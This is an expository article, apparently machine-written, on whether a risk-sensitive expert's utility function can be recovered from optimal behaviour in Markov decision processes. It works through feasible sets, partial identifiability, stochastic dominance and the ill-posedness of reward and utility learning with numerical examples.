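# Can a risk-sensitive expert's utility function be recovered from optimal behaviour in Markov decision processes?

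## What is being inferred, and from what behaviour?

Utility learning is the problem of inferring an agent's attitude to risk from its decisions when the observer already knows what the agent is trying to collect. Suppose two investors both want money, face the same options and know the same odds, but one puts everything into a volatile fund and the other buys government bonds. Since their goals and beliefs are the same, they must differ in how much they would give up to avoid a bad outcome. Economists describe such attitudes with a utility function, which assigns a value to each total the agent might collect. The question is whether an observer can recover this function from the agent's behaviour.

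Most research on inferring motives from behaviour looks for a reward function that explains an expert's actions. This problem is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Ng and Russell posed it in this form in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents rewards to pursue. Most later work assumes that the expert is indifferent to risk. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead hold the reward fixed and infer the expert's utility function.

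### A two-step environment

An environment is a finite-horizon Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions with random outcomes. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a horizon H, the number of steps in one episode. Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state from the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of state and action. The expert is the agent whose behaviour the observer studies, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action at each step.

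In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, the horizon is 2. The expert starts in state s0 and chooses between action a1, which earns an immediate reward of 1, and action a2, which earns 0.5. The expert then moves at random to a good, middling or poor state, where the second reward is 1, 0.5 or 0 respectively, whatever the expert does. The probabilities of reaching the good, middling and poor states are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 after a1, and 0.8, 0.2 and 0 after a2.

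The return is the total reward over the episode, and a policy's return distribution lists the probability of each possible return:

| Return | Probability after a1 | Probability after a2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 |

For an agent that cares only about its total reward, this table contains everything relevant to the choice. Each policy gives a probability distribution over returns. The average return is 1.35 after a1 and 1.40 after a2, so an expert that wants the highest average takes a2, although only a1 can yield the highest return.

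### Expected utility and the shape of the curve

A utility function U represents the expert's attitude to risk by assigning a value to each return. A policy's expected utility is the average of these values, weighted by the probabilities in its return distribution. The expert picks the policy with the highest expected utility.

The curvature of U carries the attitude to risk. If U is concave, each further unit of return adds less value than the one before, so a possible loss outweighs an equally likely gain of the same size. Such an expert prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average and counts as risk-averse. A convex U has the opposite effect and describes a risk-seeking expert. A linear U makes expected utility rise and fall with the average return, which is risk neutrality. In the two-step environment, four curves give these results:

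| Utility of return x | Attitude | Expected utility of a1 | Expected utility of a2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(2x) | risk-averse | 1.63 | 1.67 | a2 |
| x | risk-neutral | 1.35 | 1.40 | a2 |
| x²/2 | risk-seeking | 0.96 | 1.00 | a2 |
| x⁴/8 | strongly risk-seeking | 0.57 | 0.53 | a1 |

Three different attitudes to risk lead to the same action here. Only an expert with a very strong preference for high returns would choose a1, because its average return is lower.

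The classical justification for representing an attitude to risk with a single utility curve is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. The theorem assumes that an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and its preferences never form a cycle (transitivity). If it ranks three lotteries, some mixture of the best and the worst is as good to it as the middle one (continuity). If it prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with a third in the same proportion doesn't change that preference (independence). An agent that obeys these axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, even if it never calculates one.

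That function is, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, "unique up to positive affine transformation". One may multiply it by a positive number and add a constant, and nothing else. The reason is short. Put V(x) = aU(x) + b with a > 0. For any random return G,

E[V(G)] = a·E[U(G)] + b,

so V and U rank all lotteries identically, and no choice could ever distinguish them. The zero and the unit of utility are therefore conventions, much like those of a temperature scale. Lazzati and Metelli settle them by requiring U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. Any continuous, strictly increasing V on the interval from 0 to H can meet this requirement after the rescaling

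U(x) = H · (V(x) − V(0)) / (V(H) − V(0)),

where the denominator is positive because V increases. The requirement excludes no attitude to risk. It turns every linear utility into U(x) = x and leaves the shape between the two fixed ends as the thing to learn. It also means that the numbers in one row of the table above say nothing about those in another: an expert with utility √(2x) does not enjoy its episodes more than the others do.

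The theorem's uniqueness claim requires the agent's preferences over all lotteries to be known. An observer of the expert's behaviour learns only which lottery the expert most prefers among those that one environment offers.

### The model of the expert

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the expert's policy maximises

E[U(r1 + r2 + … + rH)],

where r1 to rH are the rewards of the successive steps and U is continuous and strictly increasing. The expert knows the transition probabilities and the rewards, and it makes no mistakes.

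The model applies U once, to the total reward, so a high early reward can change how the expert views a later gamble. Applying U to each step's reward and adding up the results would give a much simpler model, in which the transformed rewards are just new rewards and the expert is risk-neutral about their sum.

An expert with a linear U maximises average return, like the expert of Ng and Russell. If the environment contains no chance, U has no influence on behaviour, because each policy leads to one certain return and every strictly increasing U ranks those returns in the same order. All experts then agree on which policies are best.

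### Why money in hand matters

A risk-neutral expert always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. Such a policy is called Markovian. Under a curved utility, there may be no optimal Markovian policy, because the best action can also depend on past rewards. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with a state where the expert can take 50 euros for sure or a gamble that yields 150 euros or nothing. The expert may reach that state having earned either nothing or 1,000 euros. They expect that most people would take the sure 50 if they had earned nothing, and might well gamble if they had already earned 1,000.

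Suppose the odds are even and the utility is √x (its scale does not affect the choice). With nothing in hand, the expert takes the sure option, because its utility is √50 ≈ 7.07 and the gamble's expected utility is ½√150 ≈ 6.12. With 1,000 euros in hand, the expert gambles, because the sure option's utility is √1,050 ≈ 32.40 and the gamble's expected utility is ½(√1,000 + √1,150) ≈ 32.77.

The certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the expert finds exactly as good as the gamble, expresses the comparison in euros. It is 37.50 euros for the penniless expert and about 73.70 euros for the one with 1,000 in hand, while the average win is 75. The utility curve is steep and strongly bent near zero and almost straight further out, so risk greatly reduces the gamble's value to the penniless expert but barely reduces it for the richer one. The state, the options and the utility function are identical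 in both situations.

An expert does not always need to remember the reward accumulated so far. Under a linear utility, past reward y adds the same constant to the value of both options, so it doesn't affect which is better. Under an exponential utility, it multiplies both values by the same positive factor, because e^(γ(y+z)) = e^(γy) · e^(γz), where z is future reward, so the comparison is again unchanged. Under other utility functions, past reward may change which option is better.

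Lazzati and Metelli state that there is an environment in which the best Markovian policy, which ignores the reward already earned, falls short of the optimum by 0.5 in expected utility. The numbers in their proof do not give that figure. The proof defines one utility value by a quadratic equation that has no real solution, and the approximate value it uses, 2.6, gives a loss of about 0.40. The claim is still correct, and changing the numbers while keeping the layout of their environment confirms it.

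The expert first receives a reward of 1 or 0, with equal probability. In either case, the expert then reaches the same state and chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and an even gamble on 1 or 0. Let H = 5, with no reward in the remaining steps, and let U(0.5) = 2.1, U(1) = 2.2, U(1.5) = 2.35 and U(2) = 4.5.

- An expert that always takes the sure option ends with 1.5 or 0.5, for an expected utility of (2.35 + 2.1)/2 = 2.225.
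- An expert that always gambles ends with 2, 1, 1 or 0, each with probability one quarter, for (4.5 + 2.2 + 2.2 + 0)/4 = 2.225. Tossing a coin between the two options gives 2.225 as well.
- An expert that gambles after earning 1 and plays safe after earning 0 obtains ½ · (4.5 + 2.2)/2 + ½ · 2.1 = 2.725.

The difference is exactly 0.5, a tenth of the utility scale. A difference this large requires an unusual curve that rises steeply just above 0 and just below 2 and is nearly flat in between. The example shows that forgetting can reduce utility by this much, but not how much it typically does.

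Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step environment with monetary rewards, for each combination of state, step and money earned so far. Ten gave answers that depended on the money earned. This is evidence against models in which the expert has no memory, but it is only weak evidence for expected utility, because the group was small and drawn from colleagues, the questionnaire itself mentioned past earnings, and many other decision rules also depend on them.

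### Putting the running total into the state

To act optimally, the expert needs only one number from the past, the reward accumulated so far. A policy that depended on the entire past would be impractical to compute and hard to observe. Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, showed that one can treat the pair (s, y), the current state and the accumulated reward, as the state of a new decision process, an idea they trace to work by Kreps in 1977. In this process the expert earns nothing until the end, when it receives the utility U(y) of its final total. The objective is then an ordinary expected reward, so it can be maximised by ordinary dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step.

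Write V_n(s, y) for the highest expected utility that the expert can still reach with n steps to go. At the end,

V_0(s, y) = U(y),

and before that

V_n(s, y) = max over actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V_(n−1)(s′, y + r(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For every action, the planner adds the reward to the running total, looks up the value of each pair that may follow, and averages. The best action at each pair (s, y) forms an optimal policy. In the example with the euros, the single state becomes two entries, one for y = 0 and one for y = 1,000, and nothing prevents the planner from writing "safe" in the first and "gamble" in the second.

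Bäuerle and Rieder wrote mainly about minimising costs but note that the same argument covers rewards. They also prove that the second component is not needed under exponential utility, which is consistent with the cancellation above.

The method needs a larger table because different sequences of states and actions can produce different totals, and the number of possible totals may grow exponentially with the horizon H. Wu and Xu (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Process and Learning under General Utility Functions*, approximate the totals on a finite grid, which keeps planning tractable but introduces a controlled error. If there are S states and the grid has spacing ε, the enlarged process needs on the order of S·H/ε pairs of state and total at each step.

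The enlarged state also helps an observer, who has to record only the expert's state, the time step, and the reward earned so far, instead of the whole history. Since the rewards are known, the observer can calculate the reward earned so far by adding them up.

### Three inverse problems

The model has two ingredients that an observer might lack, the reward and the utility. Lazzati and Metelli separate the resulting problems:

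1. The observer knows the reward and infers the utility.
2. The observer knows the utility and infers the reward. With a linear utility this is the standard problem of inverse reinforcement learning.
3. The observer knows neither and must infer both.

The third is the most realistic and by far the hardest, because caution can be mistaken for part of the reward function, or the reverse. The first, utility learning, suits situations where the stakes are visible, such as money won or lost. Lazzati and Metelli also regard it as a step towards the third.

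Utility learning is the problem of finding an expert's utility function when the observer knows the expert's policy and the environment, including its transition probabilities and rewards. The observer assumes that the policy is optimal for some utility function in the permitted class, which consists of continuous, strictly increasing functions with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H.

The behaviour bears on the answer in only one way, by ruling out every utility function under which the expert should have acted differently. What survives is the feasible set, which contains each permitted U such that

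expected utility of the expert's policy under U = highest expected utility of any policy under U.

Suppose the expert in the two-step environment chooses a1. Its utility must then satisfy

0.1·U(2) + 0.5·U(1.5) + 0.4·U(1) ≥ 0.8·U(1.5) + 0.2·U(1).

With U(2) = 2 this simplifies to 3·U(1.5) ≤ 2 + 2·U(1). Of the four curves in the earlier table, only x⁴/8 satisfies this inequality (1.90 against 2.25). A utility under which a1 and a2 are equally good also belongs to the feasible set, since an expert with that utility could have chosen a1.

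In longer environments, the same condition applies at each step. Lazzati and Metelli show that a utility is feasible exactly when the expert's action is optimal at every combination of state, step and accumulated reward that its policy reaches with positive probability. Combinations that the expert never reaches impose no condition of their own, because the expert demonstrates no action there.

The utility function is identifiable if the feasible set has exactly one member. If the set has several, as it does in a single environment, the utility is only partially identifiable. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains the statistical meaning of identifiability for rewards. If two candidate rewards produce data with the same distribution, no estimator based on those data can tell them apart. More observations of the same expert in the same environment would not shrink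 the feasible set, because its definition already assumes that the observer knows the expert's policy perfectly, as if from infinitely many episodes.

### What the utility would be good for

An observer needs only the policy to know what the expert does in this environment. Lazzati and Metelli give three reasons for wanting the utility function behind it, and each requires something slightly different.

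The first is prediction. A bank that has seen a client choose among savings plans may want to know what the client would do with a new product with different odds and payoffs. An inferred utility is good enough for this if it makes the same policies optimal in the new environment as the expert's true utility does.

An inferred utility function can be used to imitate the expert. For example, someone who builds an automated driver may want it to accept the same trade-off between speed and danger as its owner. The builder computes a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for the inferred utility function, and the imitation succeeds if that policy also has high expected utility under the owner's true utility function.

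Evaluation is the most demanding task. The observer wants to know how much the expert would value any given policy, including policies that neither of them would choose. Lazzati and Metelli measure the error as the largest gap, over all policies, between the expected utility under the true function and under the inferred one. The actual values of these expected utilities matter, and comparing them makes sense only because both functions share the scale fixed by U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H.

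Of the three, only imitation has an obvious alternative to inferring the utility function. As long as the environment stays the same, the builder can copy the expert's actions directly.

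## Why can one environment not determine the utility?

One environment cannot determine the utility because the expert's behaviour in it yields only inequalities, which involve the utilities of only finitely many returns. Lazzati and Metelli give one example of this ambiguity. A short argument about the gaps between returns shows that it arises in every finite environment, whatever the expert does there.

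### The feasible set as a list of inequalities

Compare the expert's policy with any alternative policy. Let p_E(g) be the probability that the expert's policy ends with return g, and p_A(g) the same probability for the alternative. The expert's policy is at least as good as the alternative under U if

Σ U(g) · (p_E(g) − p_A(g)) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the possible returns g. A utility function belongs to the feasible set exactly when it satisfies this inequality for every alternative policy. The observer can compute both probabilities, so the differences in brackets are known numbers and the values U(g) are the unknowns.

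Suppose again that the expert in the two-step environment chooses a1. The differences are 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 at return 1, 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 at return 1.5, and 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 at return 2. The inequality is therefore

0.2·U(1) − 0.3·U(1.5) + 0.1·U(2) ≥ 0,

and regrouping the terms gives

0.1·(U(2) − U(1.5)) ≥ 0.2·(U(1.5) − U(1)).

The observer learns from the choice of a1 only that the expert values the step from 1.5 to 2 at least twice as much as the step from 1 to 1.5.

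This environment offers only one real alternative. Most environments have infinitely many policies, since an agent may randomise and may use its whole history, but a finite list of inequalities is still enough. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that for any policy that uses the whole history, there is one that uses only the current state and the accumulated reward and produces the same distribution of both at every step. The two policies therefore have the same return distribution.

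Randomising adds no new conditions either. Each combination of state, step and accumulated reward occurs at most once in an episode, so a randomising agent could make all its random draws before the start and then follow a deterministic policy. Its return distribution is a weighted average of the return distributions of deterministic policies, so its inequality is the same weighted average of theirs. The observer therefore needs only one inequality for each of the finitely many deterministic policies on the enlarged state.

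Decision analysts obtain the same kind of inequalities when they question people directly. In *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023), each choice between two lotteries adds one linear inequality, and the utilities that satisfy all of them form a convex set, which shrinks as the questions continue. The feasible set here is also convex because its inequalities are linear. If U and V both satisfy every inequality, so does any weighted average of the two, which is also continuous and strictly increasing, with the same fixed ends. So if two different utilities are compatible with the observed behaviour, infinitely many are. *A Robo-Advisor System* (2024), which infers an investor's utility from a questionnaire, notes that several utilities commonly fit the answers and selects a pessimistic one.

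### Checking one decision at a time

Comparing whole policies produces many redundant inequalities. Take the environment from the first section in which the expert earns 1 or 0 with equal probability and then chooses between a sure 0.5 and an even gamble on 1 or 0. Suppose that it gambles after earning 1 and plays safe after earning 0. There are three alternative policies, and after simplification they give these inequalities:

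- Always playing safe: U(2) + U(1) ≥ 2·U(1.5).
- Always gambling: 2·U(0.5) ≥ U(1).
- Playing safe after earning 1 and gambling after earning 0: U(2) + U(1) + 2·U(0.5) ≥ 2·U(1.5) + U(1).

The third inequality is the sum of the other two, so it adds no further constraint. The first concerns only the decision when the total so far is 1, and the second only the decision when it is 0. If ten different totals were possible at that state, there would be 1,023 alternative policies but only ten such decisions to check.

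Lazzati and Metelli's state-by-state test from the first section generalises this. It requires the expert's action to be optimal at every combination of state, step and accumulated reward that the expert's policy reaches. An action's value there is the sum that the recursion for V_n maximises, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

To see why this is equivalent to comparing whole policies, suppose the expert reaches some combination with probability q, and another action there has a value higher by d. The expert could act as before until that point, then take the better action and continue optimally. This would raise its expected utility by at least q·d, so its policy was not optimal. Conversely, suppose the expert takes a best action at every combination it reaches. Working backwards from the last step, we find that its expected utility equals V_n at each of these combinations. At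 the starting point, V_n is the highest expected utility of any policy, so the expert's policy is optimal.

The local test is more complicated when a rejected action could have led to a situation the expert never reaches, because the test then depends on the value of that situation. The observer has no demonstration from there and must work out the best continuation separately for each candidate utility. A single comparison between two actions may therefore require many linear inequalities, one for each way of continuing after the rejected action.

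### Gaps between the possible returns

All these inequalities involve U only at returns that can occur. With S states, A actions and horizon H, there are at most (S·A)^H sequences of states and actions, each with one return. There are therefore finitely many possible returns, while U is defined on the whole interval from 0 to H.

The general argument for ambiguity follows directly:

1. Let U be any feasible utility. Since finitely many points cannot fill an interval, there are two returns a < b between 0 and H such that no possible return lies strictly between them.
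2. Define V as equal to U outside that gap. Inside it, let V follow any other continuous, strictly increasing curve from U(a) to U(b).
3. V is continuous and strictly increasing, with V(0) = 0 and V(H) = H, so it belongs to the permitted class.
4. V and U agree at every possible return. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under V as under U.
5. The expert's policy is optimal under U, so it is also optimal under V. V is feasible too.

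The curve in step 2 can be redrawn in infinitely many ways, so the feasible set is always infinite. The two-step environment has a large gap because no policy can end with a return between 0 and 1. On that interval, one may replace U with U(1)·x^k for any positive k. The utility of 0.5 is then about 0.1 per cent of U(1) when k = 10 and about 93 per cent when k = 1/10.

Step 4 is stronger than the argument needs because it covers every policy, not only the expert's. Even an observer who knew the exact expected utility that the expert assigns to each policy could not tell V from U.

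Behaviour in one environment usually doesn't determine U even at the possible returns, as the two-step environment shows. If it did, those values would nearly determine the rest of the curve in some environments. When the rewards vary finely and the horizon is long, the possible returns may lie close together, and because U is increasing, its value between two neighbouring returns must lie between its values at those returns.

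### How much the choice of a1 leaves open

Lazzati and Metelli use the two-step environment to show that several utilities can explain the same behaviour. To see how many remain after the expert chooses a1, let u = U(1) and v = U(1.5). Since U rises strictly from 0 to 2, the admissible pairs (u, v) satisfy 0 < u < v < 2, which defines a triangle of area 2 in the plane.

In this notation, the inequality for the choice of a1 is

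v ≤ (2 + 2u)/3.

For a given u, the remaining values of v run from u up to (2 + 2u)/3, which is a range of length (2 − u)/3. Adding up these lengths for all u from 0 to 2 gives the remaining area:

∫₀² (2 − u)/3 du = (4 − 2)/3 = 2/3.

One third of the triangle remains. All pairs have equal weight in this fraction, so it is not a probability. An observer who thinks that most people are somewhat risk-averse would weight the pairs very differently.

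The choice does show that the expert is neither risk-neutral nor risk-averse over the whole range. It requires U to rise at least twice as much from 1.5 to 2 as from 1 to 1.5. U is strictly increasing, so both rises are positive. A linear utility would make them equal, and a concave utility would make the second no larger than the first, so neither can meet the requirement.

It would be a mistake to infer that the expert is risk-seeking. A convex utility must have a slope that never falls, so its average slopes from 0 to 1, from 1 to 1.5 and from 1.5 to 2 must satisfy

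u ≤ 2(v − u) ≤ 2(2 − v),

which means 3u/2 ≤ v ≤ 1 + u/2. These pairs fill a smaller triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1.5) and an area of 1/2. The choice of a1 cuts this down to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 2/3) and (0.8, 1.2), whose area is 4/15. Reversing the inequalities for concave utilities gives a triangle with corners (1, 1.5), (4/3, 2) and (2, 2) and an area of 1/6. Dividing by the total areas gives these shares:

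| Shapes that a pair (u, v) allows | Share of all admissible pairs | Share of pairs left after a1 |
|---|---|---|
| A concave utility | 1/12 | 0 |
| A convex utility | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| Neither | 2/3 | 3/5 |

Most of the remaining pairs belong to experts that are cautious in one range and adventurous in another. For example, the pair u = 1.5, v = 1.6 satisfies the inequality, since (2 + 3)/3 ≈ 1.67. This utility rises steeply up to 1, is almost flat from 1 to 1.5 and then steepens again. An expert with this utility would prefer a sure return of 1 to a gamble between 2 and 0 unless the chance of 2 exceeded 75 per cent. An expert with the utility x⁴/8 would accept the same gamble at any chance above 6.25 per cent, yet both experts choose a1.

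The observer has learned only how U(1) and U(1.5) relate to each other. Taken separately, each value can still lie anywhere between 0 and 2.

If the expert had chosen a2, the observer would have learned even less. Two thirds of the triangle would remain, including all the concave pairs, the linear one and 7/15 of the convex ones.

### Strict preferences and exact ties

The leftover region in the two-step environment is not peculiar to its numbers. When an expert strictly prefers its policy to the alternatives, it would usually keep doing so if its utility were slightly different. A bound by Lazzati and Metelli shows how much the utility can change. Suppose that U and V differ by at most δ at every possible return. For any policy with return probabilities p(g),

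|Σ p(g)·V(g) − Σ p(g)·U(g)| ≤ Σ p(g)·|V(g) − U(g)| ≤ δ,

because the probabilities add up to 1. No policy's expected utility changes by more than δ when V replaces U.

Suppose that under U the expert's policy beats every deterministic policy with a different return distribution by at least m > 0. Switching to V can lower the expected utility of the expert's policy by at most δ and raise that of any of these other policies by at most δ. The lead is still at least m − 2δ, so V is feasible whenever δ ≤ m/2. When the preference is strict, the expert's behaviour is therefore compatible with a band of utilities around the true one, which can differ from it even at returns that do occur.

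For the utility x⁴/8 in the two-step environment, the expected utility of a1 is 0.5664 and that of a2 is 0.5313, so a1's lead, m, is about 0.035. The bound guarantees that a1 is also optimal for any permitted utility within about 0.018 of x⁴/8 at returns 1 and 1.5. In fact, a1 stays optimal under any change up to about 0.07, because the lead is 0.2·u − 0.3·v + 0.2, and changing u and v by at most δ reduces it by at most 0.5·δ. The general bound guarantees only a quarter of this range because the two policies' return distributions overlap, so part of any change in U affects both policies equally.

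Only exact ties can remove this freedom. If the observer knows that the expert finds two policies equally good, for example because it has seen the expert use both, the inequality becomes an equation:

Σ U(g) · (p_1(g) − p_2(g)) = 0,

where p_1 and p_2 are the return probabilities of the two policies. This is much more informative than an inequality, but it is still a single equation, whereas there is one unknown for each possible return strictly between 0 and H.

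In the two-step environment, indifference between a1 and a2 would mean that v = (2 + 2u)/3. The triangle shrinks to a line, along which u can take any value between 0 and 2. Near one end, where u = 0.1 and v ≈ 0.73, most of the utility comes from the last half unit of return. Near the other end, where u = 1.9 and v ≈ 1.93, the expert is almost satisfied once it has 1. The observer would know the exact ratio between the two upper steps in utility, but not how large either is relative to the utility of the first unit.

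An environment with several decisions could contain several ties, and enough independent equations from these ties would fix U at every possible return, but not between those returns. Ties are also rare unless somebody arranges them, because a small change in the transition probabilities generally breaks them. Arranging a tie in advance requires knowing the utility that the observer is trying to recover, although an observer who can vary the environment may find a tie by searching.

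### Environments that exclude no utility at all

In some environments, the observer cannot rule out any permitted utility function, so the feasible set is the entire permitted class. The simplest examples are environments without chance, where all experts agree on the best policies, as the first section explained.

Adding chance doesn't necessarily help. If a2 in the two-step environment led to the good, middling and poor states with the same probabilities as a1, the expert would face a lottery, but a1 would give 0.5 more than a2 in each case. Every expert would choose a1, so the observer would learn nothing from the choice.

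The general condition is first-order stochastic dominance. One return distribution dominates another if, for every level g, it gives at least as high a probability of a return of g or more. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that this holds exactly when every increasing utility function gives the first distribution at least as high an expected utility as the second.

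For finitely many returns, the reason becomes visible if one splits the utility of a return into steps. List the possible returns in order, g_0 < g_1 < … < g_n. An episode that ends with g_k has utility U(g_0) plus all the steps up to g_k, so a policy's expected utility is

U(g_0) + Σ P(G ≥ g_i) · (U(g_i) − U(g_(i−1))),

where G is the policy's random return and i runs from 1 to n. Let D_i be the expert's probability of reaching at least g_i minus the alternative's. The expert's advantage over the alternative is then

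Σ D_i · (U(g_i) − U(g_(i−1))).

If no D_i is negative, the expert's policy dominates the alternative, and its advantage cannot be negative under any utility because every step in U is positive. If some D_j is negative, the observer can exclude a utility that makes almost all of its rise from 0 to H between g_(j−1) and g_j, and rises by a total of only ε elsewhere. The advantage under this utility is at most (H − ε)·D_j + ε, which is negative once ε is small enough.

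Behaviour in an environment therefore rules out no utility function exactly when the expert's return distribution dominates that of every alternative policy. The observer can learn something only if at least one rejected policy had a higher chance than the chosen one of reaching some level of return.

The original two-step environment passes this test. The probability of reaching at least 1.5 is 0.6 after a1 and 0.8 after a2, while the probability of reaching 2 is 0.1 after a1 and 0 after a2. Although the average return is higher after a2, neither action dominates the other, so either choice rules out some utilities.

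Dominance can also rule out the model of the expert. *Loss Aversion and State-Dependent Linear Utility Functions for Monetary Returns* (2024) proves a strict version of the result, in which a distribution that dominates a different one has strictly higher expected utility under every strictly increasing utility. If the expert chose the strictly dominated policy, the feasible set would be empty. The observer would have to conclude that the expert makes mistakes, misunderstands the environment or wants something other than the assumed reward.

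Randomness after a decision can make the choice less informative about the expert's utility. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) shows that, for any finite set of gambles, there is an independent background risk that leads everyone who respects first-order dominance to prefer gambles with higher averages. Experts with very different utilities would then all behave as if risk-neutral.

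A milder form of this effect appears if one adds a third step to the two-step environment, in which a coin toss gives a further reward of 0 or 0.5. The differences D_i between a1 and a2 become −0.1 at return 1.5, −0.05 at return 2 and +0.05 at return 2.5. An expert now chooses a1 only if

U(2.5) − U(2) ≥ 2·(U(1.5) − U(1)) + (U(2) − U(1.5)).

Before the change, a1 had the better chance of reaching 2, but now its only advantage is at the highest totals. But returns cannot exceed H, so such noise always has a highest value. In this example, a1 will always offer some chance of a total that a2 cannot reach, so some extreme utilities would still favour a1.

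If the coin toss came before the decision, the expert would know the result when it chose between a1 and a2. The observer could then see which action the expert chooses with 0 in hand and which it chooses with 0.5 in hand. The first choice would give an inequality for returns 1, 1.5 and 2, and the second would give another for returns 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

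## In what sense is inverse learning ill-posed, for rewards and for utilities?

In 1902 Jacques Hadamard called a mathematical problem well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and it changes continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of these requirements is ill-posed. Utility learning in a single environment fails uniqueness, because the feasible set is infinite whenever it is not empty. Inverse reinforcement learning also fails uniqueness, but for a different reason, and the two problems differ on existence and continuity as well.

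### Existence

If the reward is the same for every state and action, every policy collects the same total, so any behaviour is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give this constant reward as an extreme case of a difficulty that Russell noticed in 1998. It is always a solution to the basic form of inverse reinforcement learning, but it explains nothing about the expert.

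Unlike reward learning, utility learning can have an empty feasible set. Permitted utility functions must be strictly increasing, so none of them can explain an expert that picks a strictly dominated policy. Suppose an expert accepts a sure return of 1 when it could have had a sure return of 2. An observer who doesn't know the reward can explain the choice by supposing that the expert prefers the first option, but if the reward is known, every permitted utility function ranks 2 above 1.

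If the observer also allowed utility functions with flat stretches, one of them would assign the value 2 to every return of 1 or more. In the two-step environment, where every policy ends with a return of at least 1, this utility, the counterpart of the constant reward, would make both actions optimal. Requiring U to be strictly increasing rules out this empty explanation, but then an explanation is no longer guaranteed to exist.

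The requirement doesn't exclude functions that are almost flat. In the two-step environment, U(1) = 1.99 and U(1.5) = 1.992 are compatible with choosing a1, since (2 + 2 · 1.99)/3 ≈ 1.9933. An expert with this utility prefers a1 by only 0.0004, on a scale from 0 to 2, so the observer can't rule out that the expert hardly cares which action it takes.

### Stability

An observer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities, so a slightly wrong estimate should change the feasible set only slightly. This can fail badly. Let H = 2, and let action a give a return of 1 for certain, while action b gives 1 with probability 1 − ε and 2 with probability ε. The expert takes a. The expected utility of a is U(1), and that of b is

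(1 − ε)·U(1) + ε·U(2) = U(1) + ε·(U(2) − U(1)).

The advantage of b is therefore ε·(U(2) − U(1)). At ε = 0 it is zero, so a is optimal under every permitted utility and all of them are feasible. At ε = 0.001 it is positive, because U(2) > U(1) for every permitted utility, so none is feasible. An error of 0.001 is enough to change the feasible set from every permitted utility to none.

Such an estimate can easily arise. Suppose the true ε is 0 and the observer sees a return of 1 in all 998 trials of b. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary observation of each outcome and so estimates ε as 1/1000.

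More data need not help. Suppose that a and b both give a return of 2 with probability one half and a return of 1 otherwise, and that the observer estimates the probability of a 2 separately for each from 1,000 trials. The two estimates are equal in only about 2 per cent of cases. In about 49 per cent, b looks better and the feasible set is empty, while in the other 49 per cent a looks better and every utility is feasible. As the samples grow, equal estimates become rarer and the probability of each of the other two cases approaches one half.

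The feasible set can jump to empty only if the expert's policy ties with another under every feasible utility. If the expert strictly prefers its policy under some feasible utility, a small enough error in the probabilities preserves that preference, because expected utilities change continuously with the probabilities. In the two-step environment, suppose the observer estimates the chances of the good and middling states after a1 as 0.11 and 0.49 instead of 0.10 and 0.50. The condition on U(1) = u and U(1.5) = v changes from v ≤ (20 + 20u)/30 to v ≤ (22 + 20u)/31, and the share of admissible pairs that remains rises from 33.3 to 35.5 per cent.

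Even in the unstable example, the expert's apparent mistake lowers its expected utility by less than 0.002, so an observer who tolerates small losses would still accept at least one utility function.

Reward learning can be unstable too, though less severely. Suppose action a always leads to state x, while action b leads to x with probability 1 − ε and to another state y with probability ε. The rewards R(x) and R(y) are unknown. If the expert takes a, every pair of rewards fits that choice when ε = 0, but only pairs with R(x) ≥ R(y) fit when ε = 0.001. The estimate may therefore exclude the true reward, but some rewards always fit.

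### Different rewards for the same behaviour

According to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, a large set of rewards typically makes the observed policy optimal, which is a much bigger problem than the constant reward alone. For example, if a state has a single optimal action, the observer could assign that action a reward of 1 or 1,000 and every other action 0.

To choose among the candidate rewards, Ng and Russell looked for the one under which the expert's policy beats every alternative by a margin, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recounts. This picks out one reward, but the expert's behaviour doesn't show that the expert's own reward has a wide margin.

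Two ways of changing a reward leave the optimal policies of a risk-neutral expert untouched in any environment. One may multiply every reward by the same positive number, which multiplies the average return of every policy by that number. One may also move reward between earlier and later steps, by a method called potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s, with Φ = 0 at the end of the episode, and replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ by action a with

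R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning uses γ < 1 and no fixed horizon, whereas γ = 1 gives the undiscounted total used for the return. Over an episode that passes through states s0, s1, …, sT, the added terms cancel in pairs:

Σ γ^t · (γ·Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)) = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) = −Φ(s_0).

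Every policy starts from s0, so shaping adds the same constant to all their average returns.

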